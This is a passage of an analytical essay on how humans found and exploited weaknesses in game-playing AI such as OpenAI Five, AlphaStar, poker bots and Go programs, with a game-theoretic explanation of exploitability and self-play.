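Only WIN.gg's version fits Berner and colleagues' totals, in which 29 teams won 42 games. Counting one win for each team leaves 13. Nine of those belong to the team with ten wins, so the other teams share four extra wins. A streak of three uses two of the four, so at most two other teams can have had such a streak. Engadget's version requires six extra wins, and GamesBeat's requires at least five on any reading. WIN.gg is not a careful source here, however, since it also reports that 42 teams beat the program.

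The outlets may have worked from a different count of teams. GamesBeat's 115 winning players would fill 23 separate teams of five, and all three versions are possible if 23 teams won. If 29 teams won, some people must have won with more than one team. The ten-game streak is not in dispute. By Berner and colleagues' count, at least 24 of the 29 winning teams won exactly once.

The ten-win team relied on split-pushing. OpenAI Five tended to gather its five heroes and attack together, and it was extremely good at the large fights that followed. A split-pushing team avoids those fights. Its players destroy undefended buildings in parts of the map where the enemy is absent, then leave before the enemy can catch them. Human players also usually respond this way to a human team that groups up early. A commenter in gwern's thread had complained that the heroes best suited to split-pushing were not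 among the program's 17. The limited selection may therefore have protected the program from its natural counter, though the ten-win team still made the strategy work.

According to ONE Esports, the humans also killed the creeps marching with the bots during attacks. Dota 2's backdoor protection makes buildings much harder to damage when an attacker has no creeps nearby, so the bots could reach the human base but do little damage to it. Creep pullers had beaten the 2017 bot in a similar way, by depriving it of its creeps. ONE Esports adds that the humans used invisibility to escape ambushes, and to attack a building and get away, and that the bots were slow to defend their own ancient. Once it was exposed, players who had bought items for damaging buildings could destroy it quickly.

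Self-play probably explains much of this. Both sides in training preferred to fight as a group, so the bots had little practice against an opponent who avoided them and raided their base. Another known weakness, related to invisibility, was the use of wards, which players place on the map to see the area around them. Some wards reveal invisible enemies. OpenAI's engineers said in the Reddit session that warding had turned out much worse than they expected. The bots sometimes dropped four wards on the same spot, and the team suspected they did this to free space for better items.

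Other weaknesses came from how OpenAI had built the program. It followed hand-written rules to buy wards and healing items, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman accepted on Twitter that training would not fix the parts that worked this way, though he thought the program could learn to deal with invisibility. The program also did not receive all the information on a human player's screen. When an enemy used Shrapnel, an attack that damages everyone in an area, the bots could not see where it was, so they walked in, took damage and walked out again. A player raised this in the Reddit session, and one of the engineers agreed that the team had missed some of what the game makes visible.

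N0tail had noticed something similar after only two games. He told his interviewer that the program had exploitable flaws in how it played around vision (what each side can see of the map). A strong professional could apparently identify the weakness from a single exhibition match, but turning it into a way of winning took more games than OG had.

### Did people get better at beating it?

If people were learning, they should have won more often towards the end of the weekend. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, was the first to beat the program, winning the 459th game in 45 minutes, a little over six hours after the Arena opened. WIN.gg reports that only three teams beat the program in the first 1,000 games.

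If those three teams won one game each, the human win rate was 0.3% in the first 1,000 games and 0.6% in the remaining 6,257. With so few wins, chance could easily produce this difference. If 42 wins were scattered at random over all the games, three or fewer would fall in the first 1,000 about 15% of the time, and none would fall in the first 458 about 6% of the time. The wins were also not independent. Without the ten-win streak, which presumably came later, the rate after the first 1,000 games is below 0.5%.

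Alpha Red's win also shows why the timing is hard to interpret. If more professional teams played on Saturday than on Thursday night, the win rate would rise even if nobody had learned anything. Separating learning from a change in which teams played would require following the same teams from game to game. This is fairly easy for the ten-win team, because a team that keeps winning with the same plan against an unchanging program has clearly found something that works. The overall rates suggest at most a modest improvement for everyone else. Whatever advice was circulating on Reddit and Discord did not let large numbers of teams win before the Arena closed.

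### Two readings of the same weekend

Brockman took the result as good news. He told GamesBeat that the whole internet had tried to break the program, and that nobody had found "the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits" that hand-written game bots suffer from. A comparison with the one-against-one bot of 2017 supports him, since visitors below professional level in Seattle won 50 prizes for beating that bot in less than a day. The people who beat OpenAI Five had an average matchmaking rating of 6,500, well within the top 1% of players, and 63% of them held the game's highest rank, Immortal. Ordinary teams did not beat the program with a clever idea, and most of the strong teams that beat it did so only once.

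But OpenAI had asked whether people could exploit the program or otherwise beat it reliably, and one team did beat it reliably. Whether its method counts as an exploit is debatable, because split-pushing is a respectable strategy against human teams, but leaving the ancient undefended is a particular weakness of this program. Brockman's claim is also narrower than the original question because he specified "easy-to-execute", and a method that only experts can carry out may still work nearly every time.

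How much the difficulty of the method matters depends on the claim. The Arena is excellent evidence that OpenAI Five would beat almost any team that sat down to play it, much better evidence than the match against OG. Berner and colleagues went further and called the program superhuman. That claim is partly about the best teams in the world, which have the expert skill the method demands. The failure of 99% of teams is therefore little evidence of what OG could have done with a week of practice.

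A human team would also have adapted, leaving someone behind to defend after losing two or three games to players who kept raiding its base. OpenAI Five couldn't do this because it was frozen, so the tenth game was no harder for the humans than the first. The comparison is arguably unfair to the program, since OpenAI might have trained it against split-pushing and run the event again. But OpenAI had already announced that it was retiring the program from competition, and its engineers told Reddit users that they had no plans to keep it open. Each new version of Dota 2 would have required more training.

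The Arena therefore shows fairly precisely how teams do over two or three games, but almost nothing about how strong teams do over 50. The best evidence on strong teams comes from the single team known to have found a dependable method. It points towards N0tail's prediction, but nobody repeated the test with other teams of the same standard.

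## Playing unannounced on a public ladder: AlphaStar

AlphaStar, like OpenAI's bots, first became known through a perfect record against professionals. It beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 on 12 December 2018 and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz by the same score a week later. DeepMind kept both results secret until a live broadcast on 24 January 2019. TLO was a leading Zerg professional, but he had to play Protoss because AlphaStar had learned only Protoss against Protoss. MaNa specialised in Protoss, and DeepMind placed him among the ten strongest Protoss players. All ten games used the same map.

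AlphaStar's 5–0 record against MaNa is compatible with a chance of losing each game as high as 45%. MaNa faced a different network in each game, so that figure applies to the average of the group. Each network had a record of only 1–0 against him, which rules out almost nothing. Changing networks also made it harder for him to learn, because a habit he noticed in the first game was useful in the second only if the next network shared it.

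The program also had physical advantages. It could see every visible part of the map at once, while a person sees one screen at a time. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, compared AlphaStar's speed in battle with that of professionals in 15 of their own games. To beat MaNa, AlphaStar needed bursts of almost 500 precise commands a minute or more, and Korzekwa found no human who clearly fought that fast. So the ten wins are not purely evidence of better decisions.

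### The game that MaNa won

During the January broadcast, MaNa played one more game, live, against a new prototype that had to move a camera around the map as a person does. MaNa won by harassment, raiding the enemy's base with a small force instead of fighting the main army. He loaded a few strong ground units into a flying transport and dropped them at the edge of AlphaStar's base. When the program brought its army home, he lifted them out, and when the army left again, he came back. The program kept turning its army around, which gave MaNa time to build one that could win. A human professional would normally leave a few suitable defenders at home. The split-pushing team in OpenAI Five Arena later won in a similar way.

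The camera is the most obvious possible cause of the program's loss. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* pointed out that AlphaStar lost as soon as it had to play without one of its superhuman advantages. Korzekwa noticed that the prototype seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its army, both of which make a player vulnerable to harassment. Shorter training may also have contributed. The prototype had trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. The agents that played TLO had trained for about as long as the prototype, and they lost 94% of their internal games against the agents that played MaNa.

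DeepMind's ratings count against both explanations. After seven days of training, the camera version was rated above 7,000 on the internal leaderboard, close to a new agent that saw the whole map and about as high as the agents that had beaten MaNa. It trained against the existing league, so it faced strong opponents from the start and may have improved more in a week than agents did at the beginning of the project.

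But those ratings came from games between programs, which suggests a third possible explanation, that AlphaStar had this weakness all along and MaNa needed six games to find it. Korzekwa thinks the camera and the shorter training mattered more, but he finds this possibility hard to dismiss. If no agent in the league harassed as MaNa did, the December agents may have been just as helpless, and their league ratings would not have shown it. The researcher Ferenc Huszár also doubted, in a tweet that Packt Hub reproduced, that the camera fully explained the loss.

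A single game can't settle the matter. MaNa also had five weeks to think about his defeats, and he may have been lucky. A player with a 20% chance of winning each game will lose the first five about a third of the time and may then win the sixth. The best test would have been for MaNa to try the same raids against the December agents, which had the full view and longer training.

### Training opponents to find weaknesses

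For the next version, DeepMind put more effort into finding such weaknesses during training. The January league already included agents that aimed to beat one particular rival. The new league made this a fixed part of the system, as *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes. It had twelve agents in training at any time, four for each race:

- One main agent, which tries to beat everyone. This is the agent that eventually plays humans.
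- One main exploiter, which plays against the current main agents and looks for ways to beat them.
- Two league exploiters, which look for strategies that no player in the whole league can handle.

All the agents start by imitating human games. The system periodically adds a frozen copy of an agent to the league as a permanent opponent. It adds a copy of a main exploiter once that exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games or reaches its time limit. The system then resets the exploiter to the version that imitates humans, and it starts looking for another weakness. After 44 days, the league had created almost 900 players.

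An exploiter is useful only if the main agent plays it often enough to learn from its defeats. With 900 opponents chosen equally often, a new exploiter would appear in about one game in 900, and the main agent could lose every one of those games without much harm to its average. Half of a main agent's training games therefore use a different rule. Agent *A* meets opponent *B* with a probability proportional to

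(1 − chance that *A* beats *B*)^*p*

where *p* is a positive number that sets how strongly the rule favours difficult opponents. With *p* = 1, an opponent that *A* beats 99% of the time has a weight of 0.01, and an exploiter that *A* beats only 30% of the time has a weight of 0.7. *A* then plays the exploiter 70 times as often. Another 35% of its games are ordinary self-play. The rest are mainly against past main exploiters and older main agents that it has forgotten how to beat.

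Forgetting is a serious problem in a game with so many counter-strategies. An agent that learns to beat one strategy may forget how to beat another, and its training can go round in circles. Counting only Protoss games, the final league contained about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only around 200 made up entirely of main agents. In each cycle, every agent beat the next at least 70% of the time. The exploiters had narrow strategies that beat some opponents and lost badly to others, while newer main agents usually beat older ones.

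DeepMind tested the value of exploiters in a smaller experiment with one map and one race. The main agents reached an internal Elo rating of 1,540 without exploiters, 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with both kinds. As the full league trained, the main exploiters became less successful, and the main agents improved against 17 strategies that DeepMind had kept out of the league for testing.

This is an attempt to build adaptation into training. A main exploiter trains at length against one opponent and is rewarded for beating it, whereas most teams in OpenAI Five Arena lacked the time, access and incentive to study theirs. If the exploiter fails, the main agent may have no serious weakness left, or the exploiter may have been unable to find it. Exploiters begin from human play, and training penalises agents for moving far from it. DeepMind had good reason for this, since agents that began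 without human data learned very little. But it probably makes exploiters less likely to find strange tactics that nobody would try against a person, such as the creep pulling that beat OpenAI's bot in 2017. DeepMind needed human opponents to find out what the exploiters had missed.

### 360 games under anonymous names

In July 2019, Blizzard Entertainment invited players on its European server to opt in to being matched against AlphaStar, and most did. The normal matchmaking system picked the program's opponents, the games counted towards players' ratings, and AlphaStar played under anonymous account names. Blizzard explained that DeepMind wanted to see how the program did when players used "their usual mix of strategies". AlphaStar also had no information about who its opponents were. David Silver, who co-led the project, called the trial a blind experiment in an interview for Scientific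 American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*.

DeepMind tested three versions. The first had learned only by imitating human games, and it played 30 games with each race. The second had trained in the league for 27 days and played 60 games with each race. The third, AlphaStar Final, had trained for 44 days and played 30 games with each race. All three had to use a camera and had tighter speed limits than in the December matches, so the complaints about those matches largely don't apply. The games took place on four of the seven maps then on the ladder.

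The first version was better than 84% of ranked players. AlphaStar Final won 61 of its 90 games. The last column of the table is based on DeepMind's count of about 90,000 ranked players in Europe.

| Race AlphaStar Final played | Games won | Rating (MMR) | Ranked players below it | Ranked players above it, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 99.93% | 60 |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 99.86% | 130 |
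| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 99.76% | 220 |

The widely quoted 99.8% sums up the fourth column. It covers only players in Europe who had been active enough in recent months to be placed in a league. South Korea, which has long dominated the game, has its own server. The figure is also a position in a ranking, not a win rate. AlphaStar was losing about a third of its games against opponents near its own level, but Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google's DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* (2019) took the figure to mean that the program could beat 99.8% of ranked players and was "nearly impossible to beat".

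How exact are these ratings? DeepMind estimated them with Blizzard's formula, in which a player rated *r* beats an opponent rated *s* with probability

Φ((*r* − *s*) / 568)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For opponents of similar strength, this formula gives a standard error of about 130 points after 30 games, so the 95% range is about 250 points either way. DeepMind wrote that, according to Blizzard and professional players, 60 games would bring the uncertainty below 50 points. If that means the standard error, the formula requires about 200 games. Even so, the main result is safe. At the bottom of its range, the Zerg version would still be in the top 0.5% of European players.

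The ratings can't show where AlphaStar stood among professionals. To check its method, DeepMind also calculated a rating for the professional TLO from 200 of his recent games and got 6,334, slightly above the best of the three AlphaStar ratings. So the ladder version was probably about as good as TLO. An earlier version with looser limits had beaten him 5–0 when he was playing his second race. DeepMind did not describe the ladder version as superhuman.

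### What the players did not know

Anonymity made AlphaStar's ratings easier to trust. The rating calculation treats games as independent and assumes that the program's strength relative to its opponents stays constant. If players had known which account was AlphaStar, some would have tried tricks they never use against people, and others would have found a way to beat it and shared it. The rating would then have depended on how much players had learned by the day of the test. People on the ladder often hide their names too, so AlphaStar was rated under much the same conditions as they were.

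The drawback of playing unannounced was that nobody could adapt to AlphaStar. Someone who lost to it and met it again later that day had no reason to connect the two games. MaNa's win in January, the prize winners' victories in Seattle and the ten straight wins in OpenAI Five Arena all depended on people knowing what they were facing. According to the research paper, the conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

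The ladder trial therefore supports DeepMind's claim of Grandmaster level, because a ladder rank measures how well someone plays against opponents who have not prepared for them. But professionals also play tournaments, where opponents know who they are and can study their earlier games. The ladder trial did not test AlphaStar under those conditions. More blind games would have reduced the uncertainty in each rating, but opponents still could not have used what they learned about AlphaStar to prepare for it.

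### How players recognised it anyway

Players began looking for AlphaStar almost at once. Gong (2019), in *Where's AlphaStar?*, reported that Reddit users had found three suspicious accounts with names made of capital I's and small l's, which look alike on screen. Each had played 60 games, and they had won 53, 53 and 52. These were almost certainly the second version's accounts, since the number of games matches DeepMind's plan. The accounts started without a rating and had to work their way up past weaker players, which makes their 88% win rate less impressive.

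According to Scientific American, people identified the three accounts after 50 games by their matching totals. DeepMind ended that round of testing while the program's rating was still rising. For AlphaStar Final, it used more accounts and switched between them regularly, so those people could not easily identify the program again.

Another clue was that, in replays, the suspected accounts never assigned their units to control groups, which human players use to select units with a single key. A Reddit user guessed that the program was giving its orders through a programming interface. The research paper broadly confirms this, since AlphaStar could select any set of units directly, without control groups.

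The Dutch player and commentator Lowko noticed odd behaviour from a ladder opponent he identified as AlphaStar. Near the end, with the game already lost, the opponent lifted its buildings into the air and dropped workers into his base to fight. Lowko won, and when he watched the replay he found that his opponent had used no control groups. He played in the Master league, the level below Grandmaster, so the program could lose to someone outside the top group. His identification is convincing, but it is an inference that DeepMind did not confirm.

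Korzekwa collected similar reports and found several recurring mistakes. The suspected program trapped its own units inside its base with its buildings, crowded its army into a dangerous narrow passage to reach a single well-placed enemy, and stuck with a plan that was plainly failing. He considered these the same sort of flaw that MaNa had exploited in January, and thought the new agents had not learned to defend against it.

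DeepMind published replays of all its ladder games with the paper, so people could study games known to be AlphaStar's. In a StarCraft forum discussion that included franzji (2019), one poster wrote that the program would repeatedly walk into the same trap, and singled out a long game in which a Zerg player had made it look foolish. Dave Churchill, a StarCraft AI researcher who reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that AlphaStar remained vulnerable to strategies it had not seen. MaNa said in DeepMind's October announcement that he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

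These reports are biased, because people share the games in which a program does something ridiculous. AlphaStar Final won two-thirds of its games despite such mistakes. We can't tell from the published results how often it would have made them against someone who was trying to provoke them. The players who beat it in its 29 recorded losses found its weaknesses by chance, if at all, and had no opportunity to try again.

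### Serral and the games at BlizzCon

On 1 and 2 November 2019, starting two days after the paper appeared, visitors to Blizzard's convention in Anaheim could play AlphaStar, this time knowing what it was. Joona Sotala of Finland, the 2018 world champion known as Serral, was among those who played it.

DeepMind's paper does not discuss individual opponents, so what is known of Serral's games against AlphaStar comes from players. Another poster in the forum discussion that franzji had joined reported, citing tweets by TLO, that AlphaStar had beaten Serral 4–1. Someone else replied that Serral had been unable to use his own equipment or set up his usual keys, which is a handicap in a game that depends on speed. The posters disagreed about which races the two had played. A forum post from a few days earlier mentions a ladder game that Serral won against AlphaStar's Terran.

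If the 4–1 score is right, it is the program's best result against a human, but this was another short match. A player equal to AlphaStar would lose by 4–1 or worse about 19% of the time, and Serral's one win in five games is compatible with his having as high as a 66% chance of winning each game. He also had little time to learn anything and was using unfamiliar equipment, much as OG had played an unfamiliar version of Dota.

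Another visitor may have come closer to properly testing AlphaStar. According to one online comment, a streamer at the same event also played without his own equipment, won seven of his ten games and largely understood how the program played by the end. The comment is weak evidence, and it doesn't establish how strong the streamer was or whether he faced the same version throughout. But he knew he was playing AlphaStar and could apply what he learned in one game to the next, which nobody could do in the 90 ladder games behind the Grandmaster claim.

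## Exploitability, and why a weak player can beat a strong program

The streamer who reportedly won seven of ten games against AlphaStar at BlizzCon may have done so by finding its weaknesses and repeatedly targeting them. He was not necessarily better at StarCraft than the Grandmasters AlphaStar beat on the ladder. In game theory, exploitability measures how much an opponent can gain by targeting a player's weaknesses.

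### Best responses

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. A strategy is a complete plan for such a game, giving the probability of each action in every situation the player could face. A frozen program is a strategy in this sense. The best response to a strategy is the counter-strategy that wins the most against it on average. The value of the game is the average result a player gets when both sides play perfectly. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define the exploitability of a strategy σ as

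exploitability(σ) = *v* − *u*(σ, *b*(σ))

Here *v* is the value of the game for the player using σ, *b*(σ) is the best response to σ, and *u*(σ, *b*(σ)) is the average result that σ gets against it.

Take someone who plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. Count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. An opponent can expect the following per game:

- always paper: 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1
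- always rock: 0.3 − 0.3 = 0
- always scissors: 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1

Constant paper is a best response, because no mixture of the three options can do better than the best single option. The value of the game is 0 and the player averages −0.1 against paper, so the exploitability is 0 − (−0.1) = 0.1. A player who chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, because every opponent breaks even on average. Two players are in a Nash equilibrium when neither can gain by changing strategy alone. In a zero-sum game, both equilibrium strategies have zero exploitability.

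The value *v* matters when the two sides are unequal. In heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, the dealer has an advantage. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, published by Bowling, Burch and colleagues in January 2015, showed that perfect play earns the dealer between 87.7 and 89.7 milliblinds a hand. A milliblind is a thousandth of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. A non-dealer who loses at that rate against a perfect dealer may be making no mistakes. The advantage cancels out if the players take turns as dealer.

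### Bad luck and average strength

Exploitability is an average over many games, so luck can hide it in a short series. Against the 40–30–30 player, someone who always plays paper will still be behind after ten games about 28% of the time. A longer series makes it easier to tell an exploit from a lucky win, because the expected lead after *n* games is 0.1*n*, while its standard deviation grows more slowly, at about 0.83√*n*. After about 185 games, the expected lead reaches 1.64 standard deviations, which luck alone would produce only about one time in 20.

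Average strength, by contrast, depends on who the opponents are. In a hypothetical club of 100 people, 90 always play scissors, nine always play rock and one always plays paper. Everyone plays everyone else once, and a draw counts as half a win. Each rock player scores 95%, each scissors player 46% and the paper player 9%. Any rating system that used these results would rank the rock players first and the paper player last, and would predict an easy win for rock over paper. But paper always beats rock, so the club's top-rated players have an exploitability of 1, the highest possible.

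The club is an example of non-transitivity, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. A rating is mostly a summary of average results, so a high one is good evidence that a program beats most of the opponents it is likely to meet, but not that it beats everyone with a lower rating. Someone whose only skill is beating that program may lose to everybody else and so have a very low rating.

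Poker programs show the same gap between average results and exploitability. Johanson and colleagues calculated the exploitability of several bots from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the top-ranked one, Rockhopper. The figures below are in milliblinds per hand.

| Bot | Average result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean, runoff version | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
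| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |
| A bot that folds every hand | – | 750 |

Hyperborean and PULPO did almost equally well against Rockhopper, but a perfect opponent would win about three times as much from PULPO. PULPO also won the competition's other event, which rewarded bots for taking the most from the whole field. Its makers had accepted higher exploitability in return for better results against weak opponents, a sensible choice for that event. A human champion who played PULPO for an afternoon would have learned very little about how much a perfect opponent could win from it.

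### Why self-play should work, and why it may not

In theory, self-play can produce an unexploitable strategy. Suppose two learning programs play *T* games against each other. A program's regret is the amount by which the best single strategy, chosen with hindsight, would have improved on its actual winnings against the same opposing play. Let the first program's total winnings be *U*, so the second program's are −*U*, and suppose neither has a regret above *R*. The best response to the second program's average strategy would then earn at most (*U* + *R*)/*T* per game, and the best response to the first program's average strategy at most (−*U* + *R*)/*T*. The values of the game for the two sides cancel out, so

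sum of the two exploitabilities ≤ (*U* + *R*)/*T* + (−*U* + *R*)/*T* = 2*R*/*T*

If regret grows more slowly than the number of games, this bound shrinks towards zero. Nobody has to show the programs any particular exploit, because the definition of regret covers every possible counter-strategy.

The proof has demanding conditions. The programs must keep regret low against all alternatives, including moves they never normally try, and the guarantee covers their average strategy over the whole of training, not the latest version. A program that only learns to beat its latest copy can cycle. If the first version always plays rock, the second will play paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each version always beats the one before it, so a rating based only on those games would keep rising even though the fourth version is identical to the first. *ApproxED* (2023), a paper on games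 with a continuous range of choices, reports that earlier methods for finding equilibria usually cycled or diverged.

This problem is one reason OpenAI kept older versions among its program's opponents and DeepMind built a league for AlphaStar. But a large network playing Go or Dota also fails to meet the other condition. It improves by small adjustments on the positions that come up in its training games, and it has to extrapolate to the rest. Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to find, and so remove, the exploits that are easy to discover. Others, like creep pulling against OpenAI's 2017 bot, can remain.

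Even an algorithm that is proven to converge can produce an exploitable strategy if it trains on a simplified version of the game. Poker researchers used to train such an algorithm on a version of hold'em that treated similar hands as identical. Johanson and colleagues measured how exploitable the resulting strategies were in real hold'em as training went on. Exploitability fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, because the extra training was fitting the strategy more closely to the simplified game. In that game, exploitability was still falling.

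### Do cycles disappear at the top?

Non-transitivity may be mainly a problem for weak players. Openings and styles counter one another among beginners, but a grandmaster beats a beginner whatever style the beginner prefers. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, turned this intuition into a hypothesis about the games people enjoy playing. They picture all the strategies in a game as a spinning top standing on its point. Height represents general strength, and width represents how many strategies at that height beat one another in cycles. The shape is widest in the middle and narrows upwards towards perfect play. It also narrows towards the bottom, since few strategies lose to everyone.

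Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, each of which beats the next. The proof gives every strategy an identity number. Both players begin by placing stones on their own halves of the board, in an order that encodes their numbers. Each then looks up in a shared table who is supposed to win, and the designated loser loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all the strategies. No one would play like this, and Czarnecki and colleagues don't claim that anyone would. The proof shows that the rules of Go allow long cycles, but it doesn't show how common they are among players who are trying to win.

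The evidence for the hypothesis comes from experiments with about 1,000 players for each of several games. The players were standard search programs with different search depths and random seeds, plus some designed to lose. The results had the predicted shape. In a simple training experiment, small populations of players cycled through the same strategies, but populations above a certain size nearly always reached the strongest strategy available. This supports the use of leagues. If the hypothesis is right, a program that is already strong also needs fewer kinds of opponent to keep improving.

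It isn't reliable evidence that a strong program is safe. The Go experiment used a 3-by-3 board. More importantly, the search programs were all general players, and none had trained to beat a particular opponent, so the results can't show how a strong program does against specialists. AlphaStar's league had both general players and specialists, and nearly all of its cycles included an exploiter. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves warn that a learning algorithm told to beat certain opponents may find a very weak strategy that beats them. They give the exploits people found in OpenAI Five as an example.

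Go provides the most direct evidence against relying on the hypothesis. Wang and colleagues trained programs that beat KataGo but lose to amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. In the simplest version of the spinning-top model, every strategy belongs to a layer and beats every strategy in the layers below. Three players who beat one another in a circle must therefore share a layer. That would put KataGo in the same layer as an amateur, which makes the layer a poor guide to what people normally mean by strength.

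The hypothesis could still be true of strategies close to perfect play. KataGo may be far stronger than every human in ordinary games and still be far below perfection, where the spinning top would be narrow. But a developer cannot tell how far below perfection a program is. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that there is no simple way to find the width of the widest layer without going through the entire game tree.

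### Measuring exploitability

For a small game, a computer can calculate exploitability exactly. It works backwards from the possible endings. At each of the challenger's decisions, it picks the action with the best average outcome, given the fixed strategy's action probabilities. When it reaches the beginning of the game, it has the value of the best response.

Limit hold'em was long thought too big for this calculation. Johanson and colleagues counted about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, which would take ten years to go through at three billion a second. They shortened the work by computing the probabilities of the opponent's hands once and using them for every hand the player might hold, up to 1,326 of them. This works because the player can't see the opponent's private cards, so those probabilities look the same whichever hand the player holds. With this and some other savings, the calculation took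 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, and no shortcut of this kind is known to be enough. Researchers instead look for one good counter-strategy and measure how much it wins. This gives a lower bound on exploitability, which is the gain of the best counter-strategy.

Even a lower bound on exploitability can reveal a serious weakness. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) used a fast approximate method to compute lower bounds for bots that play no-limit hold'em, in which players choose the size of their bets. All the bots, including those that came second and third in that year's competition, were substantially more exploitable than a player who folds every hand. The bots that grouped similar cards together would lose more than three big blinds a hand to an opponent that fully exploited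 them.

For games like Go, the counter-strategy has to be learned. Wang and colleagues describe one method, approximate best response, developed by Finbarr Timbers and colleagues. It trains a challenger against a frozen program much as in self-play, except that the challenger's search predicts the opponent's replies with the opponent's network instead of its own. The challenger therefore prepares for the mistakes this opponent actually makes. The frozen program uses little search at first and more as the challenger improves. Timbers and colleagues tested the method on a private replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. Their challenger won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it had 800 visits. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, and the players alternate colours, the replica's exploitability was at least 0.8 without search and at least 0.3 with 800 visits.

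The true figures may well be higher. Go has no dice or cards, so if a frozen program always chose the same move in the same position, someone who had beaten it once with each colour could repeat those games for ever. Its exploitability would be 1, the same as a beginner's. Real programs vary their moves a little, but every imperfect Go program probably still has a counter-strategy that consistently beats it. Good programs differ from bad ones in how hard that counter-strategy is to find. Wang and colleagues therefore judge an attack by the computation it needs as well as by its win rate. They also look for a winner that is otherwise weak, because a win by a stronger general player would not reveal a particular weakness in KataGo.

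### When a search finds nothing

If a trained challenger never wins, the lower bound on exploitability is zero, which adds nothing because exploitability can't be negative. The program may be sound, or the challenger may have been too weak to start learning. A challenger that begins with random moves loses every game to a strong opponent, so it learns little about which moves were promising. Timbers and colleagues therefore began training against easier versions of their opponent.

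From 2006, research groups entered bots in an annual poker competition, where the bots played one another over enormous numbers of hands. The top bots beat each other by tiny margins and appeared to be converging on perfect play. When Johanson and colleagues calculated exploitability in 2011, they found that even the least exploitable bot they measured would have lost 135 milliblinds a hand to an opponent that exploited it perfectly. A strong human player aims to win about 50. None of the competing bots had been searching for these weaknesses, so the close results were almost no evidence that the bots were hard to exploit.

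A failed search for exploits is some evidence that a program is hard to exploit, provided the same method has found exploits in similar programs and had plenty of time. Human opponents may also win less than the worst case, because the best response to a poker bot uses the exact probability of every action the bot might take with every hand. Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent without this knowledge was unlikely to win at the full rate. Exploitability is therefore an upper limit on what a human could gain, and a high figure is a reason to test further but does not mean that people will win.

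### A lifetime of poker

In heads-up limit hold'em, a game that people play competitively, Bowling and colleagues brought a program's exploitability close to zero. They trained the program, Cepheus, with a form of self-play based on regret. At each decision, the algorithm keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than its actual play. It then chooses among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to their size. Their version, CFR+, never lets a total fall below zero, so an action that looked bad for a long time can return as soon as it proves useful. It also goes through the whole game in every round of training, including hands and bets that good players would avoid. The computation ran for 68.5 days on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each.

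The remaining exploitability was 0.986 milliblinds a hand. Is that small enough to call the game solved? Bowling and colleagues set their standard by what a person could detect in a lifetime. They imagined someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, always using the best response and never making a mistake. That comes to

200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61,320,000 hands

The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about five big blinds, according to earlier research. The average over *n* hands has a standard deviation of 5/√*n*, and the one-sided 95% test requires 1.64 of these. The threshold is therefore

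(1.64 × 5) / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds a hand

or about 1.05 milliblinds. Bowling and colleagues rounded this down to 1, and Cepheus is just below it. In the University of Alberta's *poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015), Bowling said that even after such a lifetime, players "cannot be certain they are actually winning".

A perfect opponent might still pass the 95% test within 70 years. At 0.986 milliblinds a hand, he would expect to finish about 60,000 big blinds ahead, with a standard deviation of about 39,000, so he would pass nearly half the time and finish behind about 6% of the time. The calculation takes its standard deviation of five big blinds a hand from other players' games, and a best response might produce steadier results. Still, no real person could play this well for 70 years. By the same formula, a perfect opponent could pass the test against Hyperborean,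 which is exploitable for 135 milliblinds a hand, in about 3,700 hands, or a day and a half at the same pace.

*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the original paper, reports that the public also played Cepheus online, under 39,564 usernames, for about 3.56 million hands over two years. As in OpenAI Five Arena, most players didn't stay long, and only a fifth finished even one 100-hand match. Bowling and colleagues therefore took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands and divided each one's hands into two sets. They ranked the players on one set and measured their results on the other, so that players would not look good just because they had been lucky. The top-ranked fifth still lost 87 milliblinds a hand.

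On its own, this evidence would have the same problem as the Arena's. These players averaged only about 2,150 hands each, and a more persistent one might have found a weakness. That hardly matters for Cepheus, because the calculation covers every possible opponent, including those using strategies no one has thought of yet.

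## How an amateur learned to beat the strongest Go programs

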